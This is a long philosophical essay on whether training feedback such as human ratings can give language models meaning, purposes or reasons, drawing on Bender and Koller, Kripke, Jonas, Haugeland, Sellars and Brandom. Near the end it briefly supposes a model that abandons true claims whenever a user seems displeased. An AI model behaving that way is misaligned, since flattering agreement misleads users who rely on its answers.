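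O handles small talk well. When A sends instructions for a coconut catapult and asks how it worked for B, O has no idea what "rope" or "coconut" refers to. But B often said "Cool idea, great job!" in similar exchanges, so O sends that, and A is satisfied because A supplies the meaning of the reply. Finally, a bear attacks A, who has a couple of sticks and begs for help making a weapon, and O can't offer anything useful.

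When Bender and Koller gave the bear emergency to GPT-2, a language model from 2019, it produced "You're not going to get away with this!" Today's chatbots give sensible advice about bears. This is evidence against one part of the argument, the prediction that a system like O would fail a searching enough conversation because people always have something new to say. The evidence is weaker than it might be because O had only two people's conversations to learn from, while a chatbot's training text includes thousands of accounts of bear attacks. Developers have usually trained chatbots on human ratings too, and many models also learn from images.

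No such success would refute the definition of meaning. Bender and Koller considered systems that learn to translate from separate collections of text in two languages, with no matched sentences. They wrote that if these systems ever became as accurate as ordinary translation systems, it would perhaps show that accurate translation doesn't require understanding. That is consistent, but it makes the claim hard to test, because one could say the same about any task where both the input and the output are text.

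### What the argument leaves out on purpose

Their cleaner example uses the programming language Java. The meaning of a Java program is easy to state as the function from its inputs to its outputs. In the example, a model trains on all the Java code on GitHub, a site where programmers store their work, but has no compiler and sees no sample inputs or outputs. Then we ask it to run a program. In a parallel case, a model learns from English text and photographs with nothing linking the two, and we ask it how many dogs in a picture are jumping.

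Bender and Koller agree that these tests are ridiculous and unfair. The tests are unfair because the training data lack something that more data of the same kind would also lack, so listening for longer would not help the octopus.

Bender and Koller say, however, that their argument does not cover reading-comprehension tests or sentence pairs with labels such as "entailed", because the labels carry information about meaning. They also mention photographs paired with text, and dialogues with a record of whether the speakers succeeded, including simple signals such as eye gaze or signs of stress. They concede that a learner could conceivably get the meaning of Java from unit tests, which check that code gives the right output for a certain input. Human ratings of a chatbot's answers look like another signal of success, and some philosophers argue that RLHF supplies grounding for this reason.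 The octopus test is therefore an argument about form alone, and citing it to show that feedback can't produce understanding is a misreading.

Bender and Koller's evidence about children even suggests that the right feedback is essential. Dutch-speaking children who watch German television don't learn German from it. Babies in an English-speaking home can learn to tell Mandarin speech sounds apart after brief sessions with a Mandarin speaker, but not from Mandarin television or radio. Bender and Koller conclude that children need someone who pays attention to the same things they do, and a broadcast cannot respond to a child.

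### A robot that the model never saw

Jin and Rinard (2023), in *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, ran an experiment similar to the Java case. They used Karel, a teaching language in which a robot moves around a grid. Their version has five commands: move, turn right, turn left, put down a marker and pick one up. They generated 500,000 random programs of six to ten commands and ran each one on five random starting grids. For each program, they wrote the starting grids, the final grids and then the program as one string of tokens. They trained a standard language model with 350 million parameters to predict the next token in these strings. The model was given no explanation of what a grid was, and the strings left out the intermediate grids.

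Jin and Rinard then gave the model start and finish grids for 10,000 new problems, and 92.4% of the programs it wrote worked. During the first half of training, only about 10% of its programs had worked, and at one point its program for every problem was nine commands to pick up a marker. Its programs then became more varied, but three quarters of the way through training only 25% worked. In the last quarter, the share rose above 90%.

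A model might write correct programs without keeping track of the robot, so Jin and Rinard examined its internal activity using probes, which are small classifiers trained to read information from a network's activity. For each command the model wrote, the probe predicted which way the robot would then be facing, how far it would be from its starting point and whether it would be facing an obstacle. The simplest probe had a combined score of 63%, and the most powerful one scored 82%. In the second half of training, these scores and the proportion of working programs rose closely together.

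One objection is that the model might store only the starting grid and a list of the commands so far. A capable probe could then learn the rules of Karel during its own training and compute the robot's position from that information.

To test this, Jin and Rinard changed what the commands mean while leaving the programs alone. In one version, they swapped left and right turns. In another, they changed every command, so that "turn right" moves the robot forward and "move" turns it left. They calculated where the robot would go under the new meanings and trained new probes to predict those positions from the model's original activity. If the activity encodes only a list of commands, probes should learn the new meanings as easily as the old ones.

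| Probe | Original meanings | Left and right swapped | All commands changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 63.2% | 57.3% | 53.1% |
| One-layer network | 79.1% | 76.7% | 66.7% |
| Two-layer network | 82.3% | 80.6% | 76.1% |

The probes scored higher with the original meanings every time, so their accuracy did not come entirely from the probes themselves. Much of it may have, since the most powerful probe still scored 76% with every command changed. The final grids could also explain part of the gap, because they show where the robot ends up under the original meanings but not under the new ones.

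Jin and Rinard also report that the model's activity carries information about commands it has not written yet, but this evidence is weak. The best probe scored 77.3% when predicting the robot's state two commands ahead, while guessing that the current state wouldn't change would score 75.6%. One command ahead, the same guess beats the probe.

The start and finish grids in Jin and Rinard's experiment are inputs and outputs, so they gave the model something like unit tests. Bender and Koller had already conceded that such tests might be enough, but only if the developer equipped the learner to recognise and interpret them. Jin and Rinard used an off-the-shelf network with no such equipment, and it learned to use the grids just by predicting tokens. That equipment was therefore not necessary, at least in this small world. The experiment does not address Bender and Koller's claim about code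 with no outputs anywhere, but developers rarely face that situation, because real code collections are full of tests.

### How much meaning leaks into text

Ordinary writing may contain something like unit tests as well. In Python, a programmer can write a line asserting that x equals 3, and the program stops with an error if it doesn't. Programmers mostly write assertions that hold, so a reader who knows no Python can learn from them which expressions have the same value. In *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021) asked how much a perfect learner could learn from this kind of evidence. Their learner could query whether any two expressions have the same value in any given surrounding code.

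That is enough if every expression has the same value wherever it appears, as "2+6" does in arithmetic. The learner goes through all possible strings in a fixed order, shortest first, until it finds one equal to "2+6", which is "8". It does the same for "5+3", finds "8" again and treats the two expressions as equal. The search always ends, because it will reach the original expression if it finds no other match first.

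Variables violate the condition, since x can be 2 in one program and 6 in another. Merrill and colleagues construct a family of simple languages that a learner can't tell apart with any finite number of questions. Each language has a number M, unknown to the learner, and a function that returns "true" if its input n is less than M and "false" otherwise. Suppose the learner tries n = 10, 500 and 1,000 and gets "true" each time. M could be infinite, so that the answer is always "true", or it could be 1,001, so that the answer is "false" from 1,001 upwards. Trying larger numbers doesn't resolve this, because if the answers are still "true", M could be a finite number larger than any the learner has tried.

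This impossibility proof is valid, but it sets a very high standard by requiring the learner to be right in every context, however large. A human programmer who hadn't been told M would also fail. If we care only about values of n up to a million, the learner can learn all it needs by repeated halving, in about twenty questions.

*Transparency Helps Reveal When Language Models Learn Meaning* (2022) proves that English doesn't meet the condition for the positive result either, because in some sentences swapping two names for the same thing can turn a truth into a falsehood. "The morning star" and "the evening star" both name Venus, but a person can believe that the morning star is a planet without believing that the evening star is. So there is no guarantee that a learner could recover the meanings of English from assertions. This doesn't show that recovering them is impossible, as it is for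 the languages with the secret number. Merrill and colleagues suspect that a similar impossibility holds for English, but they don't prove it.

People leave other clues in what they write, because they mostly say what they believe and try not to waste words. Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen (2022), in *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model*, prove that if writers always did both, the probabilities of texts would reveal which sentences entail which. One sentence entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is.

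In their simplest case, writers pick sentences at random from those they believe. Suppose a third of writers think John has one cat, a third think two and a third think three. The available sentences are "John has at least one cat", "at least two" and "at least three", and each writer produces two in a row. "At least two" followed by "at least one" turns up 12% of the time, exactly as often as "at least two" twice. "At least two" followed by "at least three" turns up less than 4% of the time, because some writers who believe the first sentence don't believe the second. A reader who has never seen a cat can tell from these frequencies that having at least two cats entails having at least one.

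A more realistic writer weighs how much a sentence tells the reader against the effort of writing it. Such a writer will rarely follow "I have two cats" with "I have a cat". Write *p*(*xy*) for the probability of sentence *x* followed by *y*, and *p*(*x*$) for the probability of *x* followed by the end of the text. Then *x* entails *y* exactly when

*p*(*xy*) / *p*(*x*$) = *p*(*yy*) / *p*(*y*$)

Each side of the equation compares adding *y* with stopping. If the sides are equal, *y* is as redundant after *x* as it is after another *y*.

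Applying this equation by counting sentences in a corpus would require far too much text. Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen estimate that it would take about ten billion sentences to handle four-word sentences, roughly what GPT-3 was trained on, and ten million times as much to handle ten-word sentences. But a language model can estimate the probability of sentences it has never seen.

In *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?*, Merrill, Wu and colleagues (2024) tried the test on real models, from GPT-2 to Llama 2. It detected entailment well above chance on standard collections of sentence pairs, and tended to work better with models that predicted text better. But entailed sentences were more likely to come next, whereas the theory predicted they would be less likely. Sentences whose entailment depended on "and" or "or" did fit the theory. The reason for the mismatch seems to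 be that people repeat themselves. In samples from books, news, reviews and Wikipedia, between 0.2% and 1.9% of sentences were entailed by the five before them, far more than if speakers always avoided redundancy. The text therefore contained information about entailment, even though the theory was wrong about how people write.

This undermines the comparison with phone numbers. What people write depends on what they mean, so the written side of M carries information about the meaning side, though it may not carry all of it. A learner could know every entailment in English, including that two cats are more than one, without being able to pick a cat out of a row of animals.

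### Meaning as a place among other concepts

Reference, the link between a word and the things it picks out, may not be so important to meaning. Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, accept that Bender and Koller's octopus lacks reference, but object that Bender and Koller assumed reference to be the key to meaning without arguing for it. The word "justice" has no object you could point to, and people understand "perpetual motion machine" even though no such machine can exist.

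Even words for solid objects seem to get their meaning from something other than the examples a person has met. A country could make its postage stamps out of clear glass, or make them bigger than a house for very large parcels. Ants could use stamps made of scent. You would recognise all of these as stamps even if you had never considered them, so the word can't get its meaning from a list of the stamps you have met. Piantadosi and Hill think the meaning comes mostly from how the concept relates to paying, letters and delivery, which philosophers call its conceptual role. Force and mass in the equation *F* = *ma* are purer examples, since most people who use the equation could say little about what either ultimately is, beyond how it relates to the other and to acceleration.

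On this view, you tell what a system means by looking at how its internal states relate to one another, not by inspecting its training signal. Piantadosi and Hill argue that prediction can produce the right relations because people's concepts generated the text, just as astronomers could work out a theory of gravity from the Moon's movements because gravity generated them. They cite work in which models trained only on text recovered much of the arrangement of human colour space, with the names of similar colours close together. Given a few examples that tied words to actual colours, language models could match the remaining words to their colours.

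They treat reference as one optional part of a conceptual role, important for some words and absent for others. They compare the octopus to people who lived before anyone knew that water was H₂O. Those people had an incomplete but still meaningful concept of water.

A web of relations can fit more than one world. On a planet that was an exact mirror image of Earth, people would write the same books we do, letter for letter, apart from reports of a few particle physics experiments that distinguish left from right. They would write that the heart is on the left, meaning the side we call the right. A learner that had read all these books could reason perfectly about left and right and still not know which was which until someone raised a hand to show it. The colour experiments found a similar gap in real models, where a great deal of text left something undetermined and a handful of examples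 of another kind settled most of it. Even *Meaning and understanding in large language models*, which prefers theories on which inference fixes meaning, accepts that such theories need some interaction with the world.

Another reply accepts that meaning requires reference but denies that each speaker has to establish it through their own contact with the thing. *Agentic Large Language Models* explains that we can talk about the Andromeda galaxy or the mathematician Giuseppe Peano without having met either, because we belong to a community whose use of the names goes back to them. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen argue that a model trained on that community's writing may inherit reference in much the same way. On the mirror planet, "left" would then refer to whatever the books' writers used it to refer to, even if the model couldn't point to it.

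Neither reply has won general agreement. According to *Agentic Large Language Models*, language-processing researchers surveyed in 2022 were about evenly split on whether a model trained only on text could gain more than a trivial understanding of language.

### Adding or quadding

These disputes concern what a particular signal leaves out. The secret number M poses a more serious problem, because no finite number of answers could reveal that M was infinite. In 1982 the philosopher Saul Kripke, drawing on Ludwig Wittgenstein, raised a similar problem about meaning in general. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) covers four decades of replies to the argument.

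Suppose that a learner has practised sums only with numbers below 57, and that a teacher has corrected every mistake until there are none left. Now the teacher asks for 68 + 57. The answer is 125 if the learner has learned to add. But Kripke defines another function, which he calls quaddition:

*x* quus *y* = *x* + *y* if both numbers are below 57

*x* quus *y* = 5 otherwise

A learner who had learned to quadd should answer 5. Every correction so far fits quaddition as well as addition, just as the three Fibonacci checks fitted both the real function and the stored list.

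The teacher can put 68 + 57 = 125 into the lessons, which rules out this version of quaddition. It doesn't rule out a function that departs from addition at a thousand, or at a million. More tests can eliminate more rivals, but finitely many tests never eliminate them all. Kripke's problem is therefore far more general than the octopus problem, because a learner with photographs, a robot arm or a human teacher still receives only finitely many corrections.

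*Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge to Meaning* (2026) applies the problem to language models. It argues that learning the patterns in a finite sample can explain why a model uses an expression correctly in cases close to its training data, but can't by itself justify expecting the expression to keep its meaning arbitrarily far from that data. This is sound practical advice, since networks do learn shortcuts that match the right rule on the training cases but not elsewhere.

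Kripke, however, wanted a fact about a person that makes it true that they meant addition by "plus" all along, not a prediction. Their past answers can't be that fact, for the reason just given. A general instruction they had in mind, such as "count out both piles and then count them together", doesn't settle the matter either, because they have used the word "count" only finitely often, and a sceptic can give it a deviant reading too.

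The natural reply is that addition is simpler than quaddition. The philosopher David Lewis thought this was basically right. On his view, adding large numbers is doing the same thing as before, whereas quadding is "worse by a disjunction" because it requires doing one thing in some cases and something else in others. James Shaw has more recently defended a version that appeals only to our ordinary ideas of regularity and uniformity. Critics answer that people know what they mean by "plus" without inferring it from the simplest theory of their past sums. This is a serious objection to a theory of human meaning, but it has little force against a theory of what a trained network's states mean, because nobody expects a network to know by introspection what they mean.

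Simplicity can also be a property of the learner. The physics learner whose only adjustable parameter is *g* could not have learned a quus-like law of falling bodies from any data, and a system that could represent only addition could not learn quaddition. Large networks can represent both addition and quaddition, but their design and training method still incline them toward some functions over others. After training, we can type in 68 + 57 and check the output.

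Kripke considered a human version of this reply, that a person means addition if they are disposed to give the sum. One of his two main objections to its accuracy is that a person's dispositions are finite. Some numbers are too long for anyone to read in a lifetime, so a function that differs from addition only for those numbers would fit all of a person's dispositions. Simon Blackburn responds that a glass is fragile on Alpha Centauri too, although no glass will ever get there. Paul Boghossian thinks the comparison fails because the glass could stay just as it is, whereas the person would need something like a brain the size of the universe. On his view, what someone could do with such a brain doesn't show what they are disposed to do now.

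The other objection concerns mistakes, and it matters more for trained systems. Someone who always forgets to carry will say that 19 + 19 is 28. We want to say that they mean addition and get it wrong, but if their dispositions fix what they mean, they are correctly computing some other function. The same problem arises for a network's built-in leanings, which can explain why it answers 125 but not why 5 would have been an error by its own standard rather than its trainer's.

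Kripke bases his own solution on agreement with other people. We say that Jones means addition when Jones's answers agree with ours often enough and the mistakes look like ordinary slips. Knowing this helps us decide, for example, whether to trust a grocer to add up a bill. A language model could meet the same test, and developers more or less apply it when they reward answers that people approve of. But Wright (1984) argues that if we want an objective standard, the community "ultimately fares no better" than a lone speaker. Humans have only ever done a finite number of sums, and those sums also fit some version of quaddition.

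Kripke's problem is hard to use in defence of the thesis because it was about people from the start. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* gives the sceptical conclusion as the claim that no fact about a speaker's behaviour, mind or social life fixes what the speaker means. Kripke called the idea that nobody means anything "insane and intolerable". If a network can't understand "plus" because its record of corrections is finite, then neither can its designers or anyone who taught them arithmetic. If those people do mean addition, something besides the record settles it. It could be a natural leaning towards simple rules, membership of a community, or, as some philosophers believe, a basic fact about meaning that nothing else explains. A defender of the thesis would have to say which, and then show that no trained system could have it.

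## The argument that feedback gives a system no purposes or reasons

Someone who forgets to carry when adding 19 and 19 makes a mistake because they were trying to add. A torpedo that misses a ship has also gone wrong, but perhaps only by the navy's standard, not by any standard of its own. If feedback can't give a system its own aims, perhaps it also can't give the system anything to be right or wrong about. Philosophers began arguing about this as soon as scientists started to describe purpose in terms of feedback.

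### The torpedo that seeks its target

During the Second World War, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow tried to build a device that would predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. Asaro writes in *An historical essay on cybernetics* that the device never worked very well, but that the attempt convinced them that a machine with a purpose has to keep correcting itself. With the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth, they developed this idea into a general theory.

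Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943), in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, classify behaviour from the outside, by what goes into an object and what comes out. They call behaviour purposeful if it "may be interpreted as directed to the attainment of a goal". A target-seeking torpedo meets this definition, but a clock does not, because it works towards no final state, even though somebody designed it for a purpose. They then use "teleological" for purposeful behaviour controlled by negative feedback, meaning that the remaining distance from the goal determines what the object does next.

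This is slightly different from defining purpose as negative feedback, which is how people often remember the paper. A snake's strike at a frog counts as purposeful in their scheme, even though it is over too quickly for any correction on the way. (They also wrote that all purposeful behaviour may be considered to require negative feedback, which is hard to square with the snake.)

Rosenblueth and colleagues' best evidence came from medicine. A machine that overcorrects swings past its target, then back even further, and eventually misses. Patients with damage to the cerebellum, a region at the back of the brain, do much the same when they lift a glass of water. The hand swings more and more widely as the glass nears the mouth, and the water spills. If the same fault disrupts both movements, the same kind of mechanism probably produces both. Rosenblueth and colleagues said that no difference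 in kind between organisms and machines had appeared so far, though they admitted that no machine could yet write a Sanskrit–Mandarin dictionary.

In *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, the philosopher Richard Taylor (1950) thought the definitions in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943) let in nearly everything. *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* defined behaviour as any change in an object relative to its surroundings, so a perfectly still object counts as behaving if other things move around it. Goals raise a similar problem, since a boulder that rolls down a hill ends up in the valley without the valley being its goal. Taylor doubted that anyone could pick out the goal of an inanimate process without tacitly relying on human purposes. On his own account, purposeful behaviour comes from a desire for something and a belief that the behaviour will help to get it.

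In *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*, Rosenblueth and Wiener replied that Taylor had objected to almost everything in their earlier paper, even their use of the word "correlation". But the complaint about goals is serious, and in 1959 the philosopher Israel Scheffler illustrated it with a cat crouching in front of an empty mousehole. The cat is clearly after a mouse, but there is no mouse to send it signals.

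One possible answer is that the goal is specified inside the system. A thermostat can keep heating a draughty house towards 20 degrees even if the house never gets there, because the 20 is a setting inside the device. The cat may likewise have something in its brain that specifies a mouse. This answer keeps feedback but gives up defining purpose purely from outside. Wimsatt (1970), in *Some Problems with the Concept of ‘Feedback’*, observed that Taylor and Scheffler had mostly attacked the behaviourist assumptions and the word "teleological", and that both sides took the idea of feedback more or less for granted.

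The control theorist William Powers built a psychology on inner settings. Living Control Systems' *The Control of Perception* presents his conclusion that behaviour has a mechanism "capable of having inner purposes in the full humanistic sense". In his theory, feedback loops adjust the settings of other feedback loops. A driver's loop for staying in lane gets its setting from a loop for following a route, which gets its setting from one for arriving at work. Nobody outside the driver has to adjust those settings. But something has to fix the settings at the top, and in a torpedo an engineer does this.

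### Serving a purpose and having one

The philosopher Hans Jonas made this argument the centre of *A Critique of Cybernetics* (1953). He argued that Wiener and his colleagues had confused serving a purpose, as a hammer does, with having one, as only the carpenter does.

Sachs (2022), in *Naturalized Teleology*, reconstructs Jonas's argument using the example of a torpedo with a human pilot. The purpose belongs to the pilot, and the torpedo is just an instrument for carrying it out. If a regulator that links the sensors to the rudder replaces the pilot, the regulator is one more mechanical part and has no purpose of its own. Jonas thought it made no sense to suppose that the torpedo as a whole acquired a purpose through this replacement.

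This is unconvincing by itself, for the same reason that the ignorance of the person in the Chinese room is unconvincing as evidence that the whole room doesn't understand. No single neuron in the pilot has a purpose either, but the pilot does. Jonas needs to say what the pilot has that no arrangement of sensors and rudders could have.

Jonas argues that purpose depends on need. An organism stays alive only by continually exchanging matter with its surroundings. It doesn't depend on any particular batch of matter, but it can never stop replacing the matter it has. Jonas called this "needful freedom". A machine still exists when it is switched off, whereas an organism that stops ceases to exist. So an animal has something at stake when it chases its prey, but a torpedo has nothing at stake when it chases a target. In Jonas's view, feedback may be necessary for purpose but can't be sufficient,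 because it explains how an animal steers toward a goal but not why the animal wants to reach it.

*The Purpose of Purpose*, a forum post defending the cybernetic view, argues that anything that seems to have a purpose involves feedback somewhere, even if only in its past. On this view, a trained model whose parameters no longer change got its purpose from the feedback it received in training, and a spoon got its purpose from the person who kept shaping it until it worked. The spoon example weakens the argument, because a spoon serves a purpose but plainly doesn't have one. If a trained network is related to its training as a spoon is to its carver, then Jonas was right, and the network also serves a purpose without having one.

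A carver decides on every curve of a spoon, while nobody chooses the values of a network's parameters. This difference doesn't settle much about whether the network has purposes or reasons, since nobody chooses the course of a river either.

Jonas also made a more radical claim about how we know that organisms have purposes. He imagined a perfect mathematical physicist who could account for every particle in an animal's body. This observer would see a temporary crossing of physical processes and nothing that marked the animal as an individual acting for its own sake. Jonas said we know better because we are alive ourselves: "life can only be known by life". Sachs advises scientists not to rely on this claim. It would make it impossible to investigate whether machines have needs, because anyone who denied that a machine had them would be reporting that they failed to recognise themselves in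 it.

### A machine with something to lose

Sachs thinks that Jonas was right about torpedoes but wrong that science has no room for need. He draws on what theoretical biologists call the organisational approach. According to this approach, living things differ from other systems in that they are both open to flows of energy and matter and made up of structures that channel those flows and also produce and maintain one another. Blood vessels, for example, carry sugar and oxygen to cells, and some of those cells repair the blood vessels. A torpedo burns fuel and its gyroscope helps to steer it, but burning the fuel doesn't make or repair the gyroscope. Animals and torpedoes both contain causal loops, but only an animal's loops keep it in existence.

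If that is what need consists of, a machine could in principle have needs, since nothing in the definition mentions proteins or carbon.

Researchers built simple candidates in the 1940s. Asaro describes the "tortoises" of the neurophysiologist W. Grey Walter, small robots that wandered until their batteries ran low. A tortoise would then head for a bright light above its hutch, recharge and wander off again. W. Ross Ashby, a psychiatrist, took a more general approach with his Homeostat of 1947, which consisted of four interconnected electrical units. Ashby thought a machine should keep certain "essential variables" within a range, as a body does with its temperature. When one of them left its range, the machine would randomly change its other settings until all the essential variables were back in range.

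Neither the tortoise nor the Homeostat meets Jonas's standard. A tortoise stays intact when its battery runs flat, and someone can recharge it a year later. Ashby chose the Homeostat's range, and leaving it would not have harmed the machine. A chatbot is even further from meeting the standard, since technicians maintain its servers. Its good answers do attract the subscriptions that pay for the electricity, but that doesn't show that it needs anything, since a popular song also brings in the money that keeps it in circulation, even though a song has no needs.

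If engineers built a robot that made its own replacement parts, and whose materials decayed so fast that stopping for an hour would destroy it, the robot would need to keep working to exist. Jonas could still deny that it had purposes, but he would have to appeal to something other than need, presumably feeling, which raises the same problems about consciousness as the Chinese room. The argument from need is therefore about how a system is organised. It supports the claim that feedback isn't enough by itself, but not the claim that no artificial system could ever have what is missing.

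Even a system with purposes may lack understanding. A bacterium that swims towards sugar has needs in every sense Jonas cared about, but it doesn't know what sugar is or why it provides energy, so need is not enough for understanding. It is also not obvious that understanding requires need. A dying patient who has decided to stop eating may understand her diagnosis better than anyone else in the room. She is still a living organism, but it is difficult to say what her metabolism contributes to her grasp of the diagnosis.

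The most promising link is error. If an animal eats a poisonous berry as though it were food, it is worse off whether or not anyone interprets what it did. The animal's needs therefore supply a standard of success that doesn't come from a designer or an interpreter. But the standard is coarse. It separates food from poison, because confusing them can kill an animal, but it does little to settle whether 68 + 57 is 125 or 5. Need also isn't the only possible source of such a standard. Some philosophers derive one from the history of selection or learning that shaped a state, without appealing to metabolism.

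### Giving a damn

John Haugeland, an American philosopher who drew on Martin Heidegger, connected purpose and understanding more directly when he wrote in 1979 that "the trouble with artificial intelligence is that computers don't give a damn."

His argument starts from language. *The Prospects for AI*, Lancaster University's course notes on his essay, works through the examples. A reader needs common sense to see that "it" means the raincoat in "I left my raincoat in the bathtub, because it was still wet". Other passages require the reader to keep track of a changing situation, such as a folk tale in which a man called Khoja sees the moon in a well, tries to fish it out with a hook, falls on his back and is proud to see the moon back in the sky.

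The examples Haugeland cared about most involve a sense of self. A friend of his kept a white rat that followed her around campus. One day a dog frightened the rat, and it ran so far up her trouser leg that any movement might have crushed it. She let down her jeans "very sheepishly" and pulled it out, to applause from passers-by. German has several words for "sheepish", some suggesting stupidity and others bashfulness. Haugeland argued that a translator would have to appreciate her embarrassment to choose the right one, and that embarrassment makes sense only to a being with a self that can be "awkwardly compromised".

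This was partly a prediction, and it has failed. Lemelin (2025), in *Haugeland's understanding*, accepts that today's language models meet the kind of challenge that defeated the programs of the 1970s. In the Eurozine interview *Intelligence and the ability to take responsibility*, Haugeland contrasted his position with Searle's. He had tried to explain why the language programs of the time didn't work, while Searle argued that they wouldn't have understood anything even if they had worked beautifully. Now that language programs do work, a follower of Haugeland has to say something closer to Searle's view.

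Lemelin treats care as a precondition of understanding. He criticises "additive" views, on which a system comes to understand by gaining more parameters, training examples or modules, or by gaining a special feature that leaves the rest of its machinery unchanged. On his "transformative" view, caring changes what all the other abilities are. A being that has a life to lead, and can take responsibility for how it leads that life, has a *world* in which things matter, and on this view only such a being can understand a sentence about that world.

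Stated like this, the claim no longer predicts anything about translations, so it needs other support. Probably the best argument for it is in Haugeland's later work on objectivity. Chess players insist on legal moves rather than merely tending to make them. If a bishop turns up on a square it couldn't have reached, they stop and find out what happened. Similarly, a physicist who gets an impossible result can't just write it down beside the others, but has to find fault with the measurement, the apparatus or, in the end, the theory. Someone who didn't mind contradictions would only be producing sentences that sounded like physics.

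Haugeland's account ties caring to explanatory understanding, and a system could lack that caring and still translate well. However, the account requires persistence in the face of conflict, and it isn't clear that persistence requires a self that can feel shame. A proof checker rejects every contradiction without caring about anything, though it doesn't repair the theory. A system that detected the contradiction, traced it to a faulty assumption and tried again would be doing much of what Haugeland described.

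A student who takes up tax law purely for the salary can come to understand it very well. So a critic's objection that such a system does this only because training rewarded it doesn't rule out understanding.

### The parrot that says "red"

Other philosophers think that feedback does not give a system reasons. Robert Brandom imagines a parrot trained to squawk "That's red" whenever it sees something red. The parrot may be as reliable as any person at this, but Brandom denies that it has the concept of red. His explanation does not refer to what the parrot feels.

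The person knows what follows from the claim. If a card is red, it is coloured, and it isn't green. The person also knows what would justify the claim, such as learning that the card is scarlet. The parrot draws no conclusions from "That's red" and treats nothing as ruled out by it. It could squawk "That's green" a second later without having to take anything back. Brandom concludes that grasping a concept means mastering these connections in practice, if not in theory. In the vocabulary of *Making It Explicit* (1994), to assert something is to undertake a *commitment*, which may bring other commitments with it. A speaker may or may not have an *entitlement* to a given commitment. Two claims are incompatible if commitment to one rules out entitlement to the other.

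The parrot example draws on Wilfrid Sellars's *Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind* (1956), which introduced the "space of reasons". Sellars argued that when we call a state knowledge, we are placing it among reasons, where the person can be asked to justify what they say. We are not describing what caused the state or what it is made of.

Sellars gave the example of John, a young man who sells neckties. After the shop installs electric lighting, John tells a customer that a blue tie is green, and a friend takes the tie outside to show him his mistake. John gradually learns not to trust his first impression under the lamps. Sellars concluded that even a simple colour report involves knowing something about the conditions in which one can tell colours by looking. A parrot trained to name colours in daylight would call a white card red under a red bulb, and nothing it had learned would give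 it a reason to hesitate.

The parrot, often cited to show that conditioning can't produce understanding, shows only that an animal rewarded for one response to one kind of stimulus learns just that response. A trainer could also reward the step from "scarlet" to "red" and the step from "red" to "coloured", and withhold the reward whenever "red" and "green" came together. Parrots probably couldn't learn a whole language this way, but that is because of their own limits rather than those of conditioning.

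Sellars himself thought that human beings acquire these patterns through training. He distinguished rules about what somebody *ought to do* from rules about how something *ought to be*. Clock chimes ought to strike on the quarter hour, but only the clockmaker is obeying a rule. Similarly, a child ought to say "red" when red things are present and ought to move from "red" to "coloured". At first only the parents know this, and they correct the child until its speech fits the rule. The child can't yet follow the rule itself. Much later, it can criticise its own sentences and train somebody else.

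On Sellars's account, feedback does much to bring a speaker into the space of reasons, but he denied that a description of the feedback could replace a description of the reasons.

### Answering for what one has said

Language models make the kind of inferences that Brandom said the parrot can't. If asked whether a scarlet card could also be green all over, a model will say no and explain why. It will draw out consequences that the user hadn't thought of, and often withdraw a claim when shown a counterexample. If having a concept is just a matter of making the right inferences, a system that makes them across a wide enough range of cases has the concept.

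Brandom's theory requires more than that, because it treats commitments as social. Speakers keep score on one another by noting what each has claimed, what else that commits them to, and whether they are entitled to it. Someone who asserts that the ice is safe takes on responsibility for its being safe. If it cracks, others may blame the speaker and stop trusting their claims. A system might produce every correct inference about ice without being answerable for any of them.

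In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a customer had relied on an airline chatbot's incorrect statement that he could apply for a bereavement fare after travelling. The airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected this, held the company responsible for the statement, and ordered the airline to pay.

That was surely the right decision, but it was about liability. Courts also hold parents and employers liable for the words and actions of people who understand perfectly well what they are saying. A hermit who will never speak to anyone again still understands arithmetic. Brandom could reply that the hermit learned arithmetic in a community and still holds his sums to its standards. On this view, being answerable means treating oneself as open to correction, which a system might be able to do.

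Whether trained models are open to correction is partly an empirical question. Openness to correction means giving up a claim because the objection is good. A model that dropped a true claim whenever a user seemed displeased would be responding to the displeasure. Human ratings could encourage either habit, depending on whether the raters preferred agreement or truth. A reward is a number that carries no reasons, so the model must learn elsewhere to tell an objection that refutes a claim from one that merely annoys. Its training text contains many arguments in which people drew that distinction. A defender of the thesis would have to show why a model that learned from those arguments would still have no more grasp of reasons than a parrot, however well it distinguished good objections from bad ones.

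Another problem with strictly requiring answerability to others is that two systems with the same internal organisation and abilities could differ in whether they understood, just because people held one of them responsible and not the other. Some philosophers accept this, since whether a piece of paper is money also depends on what people do with it. But it is more surprising to say that whether somebody can follow a proof depends on how other people treat them.

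### How children get in

All children are born unable to give reasons, and most later become able to. Philosophers who write about the space of reasons disagree about how this happens. Their disagreement matters here because adults bring about the change largely by correcting children, which is a form of feedback.

Ludwig Wittgenstein began his *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) with a tribe of builders whose children learn to fetch a slab when someone calls "Slab!" He described this teaching as training rather than explanation, using *Abrichten*, the German word for training animals. An explanation would require words, which these children don't yet have, so explaining has to end in a bare readiness to go on as the teacher does.

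Wittgenstein also asked when a pupil who is learning to read starts to read. Early on, the pupil gets an occasional word right by luck, and later the teacher says that the pupil is reading. But Wittgenstein thought it makes no sense to ask which word was the first that the pupil read rather than guessed. If he was right, pointing out that no single correction turns a non-reader into a reader does little to support the thesis, because the same is true of every child who has learned to read.

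John McDowell's *Mind and World* (1994) describes the change as an upbringing. Human infants are born mere animals, and initiation into a language and a tradition turns them into thinkers who can respond to reasons. McDowell calls the result "second nature", by analogy with the way good habits of character become part of a person, and he insists that the process involves nothing occult. A language already contains many connections between reasons and conclusions before a child is born, and the child gradually learns them.

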